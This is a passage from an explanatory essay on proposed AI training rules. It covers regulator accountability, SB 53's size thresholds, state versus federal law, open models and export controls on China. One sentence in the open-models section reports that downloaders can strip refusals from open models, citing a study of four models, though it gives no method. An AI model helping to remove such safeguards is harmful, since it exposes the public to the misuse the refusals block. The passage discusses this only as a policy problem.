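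Brivael Le Pogam worries instead that nobody has explained how to control the officials who would control AI, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic's experience makes this worry hard to dismiss, because a federal court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The power to block training would give a government a much stronger weapon against a company it disliked. In June, Amodei proposed limiting that power to four named risks and adding protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Any law would need both, along with a quick appeal to a court.

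Sacks's charge is a reason to examine who writes and enforces a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary. A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

### Small companies and open models

Rules can spare most small companies by applying only above a certain size. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that have more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue and use an enormous amount of computing to train their models. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model falls far below those thresholds. A small company that tries to build a frontier model is a harder case, because its model could be just as dangerous as a large company's. The fairest way to help it would be to subsidise its safety tests rather than let it skip them.

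State laws add another burden. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal law that overrides them, because differing state rules are costly, confusing and self-defeating. That would help small firms most, since they have fewer lawyers. Amodei would let states go further than federal law, which protects the public if Congress passes a weak law and takes years to update it. Congress could reduce the conflict by setting one format for reports and tests while letting states add safety requirements.

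Open models are harder to accommodate because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals, as Yoon and colleagues did with four large open models. If a law required safeguards that kept working after release, some frontier models could not be published. A law that restricted only models whose publication adds a lot to existing risks would probably leave most developers free to publish. Exempting a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would defeat the purpose of the rule.

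### Would China simply overtake?

President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. An American law can control what Chinese companies sell in the United States but not what they train at home. If the law slows only American companies, it could leave a less careful builder ahead.

Amodei proposes slowing China as well. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, end remote access from China to data centres, and protect model weights and secret methods from theft. He also wants stronger measures against distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. He thinks a longer lead would give American companies room to be careful.

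The controls would help most if China's progress depends heavily on American chips and on copying American models. In that case, an American slowdown would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. If Chinese companies can make enough progress on their own, the controls would give American companies less time. Even in the best case, the lead Amodei describes is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so American companies could not wait for safety methods that take several years to develop.

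The objection is much weaker against a cheap, narrow filter than against a long mandatory pause, which could cause the United States to lose its lead. Amodei's September plan also called for safety coordination with China, and the two governments have since begun a dialogue on AI. Neither is likely to accept a limit on training until it can check the other's data centres.
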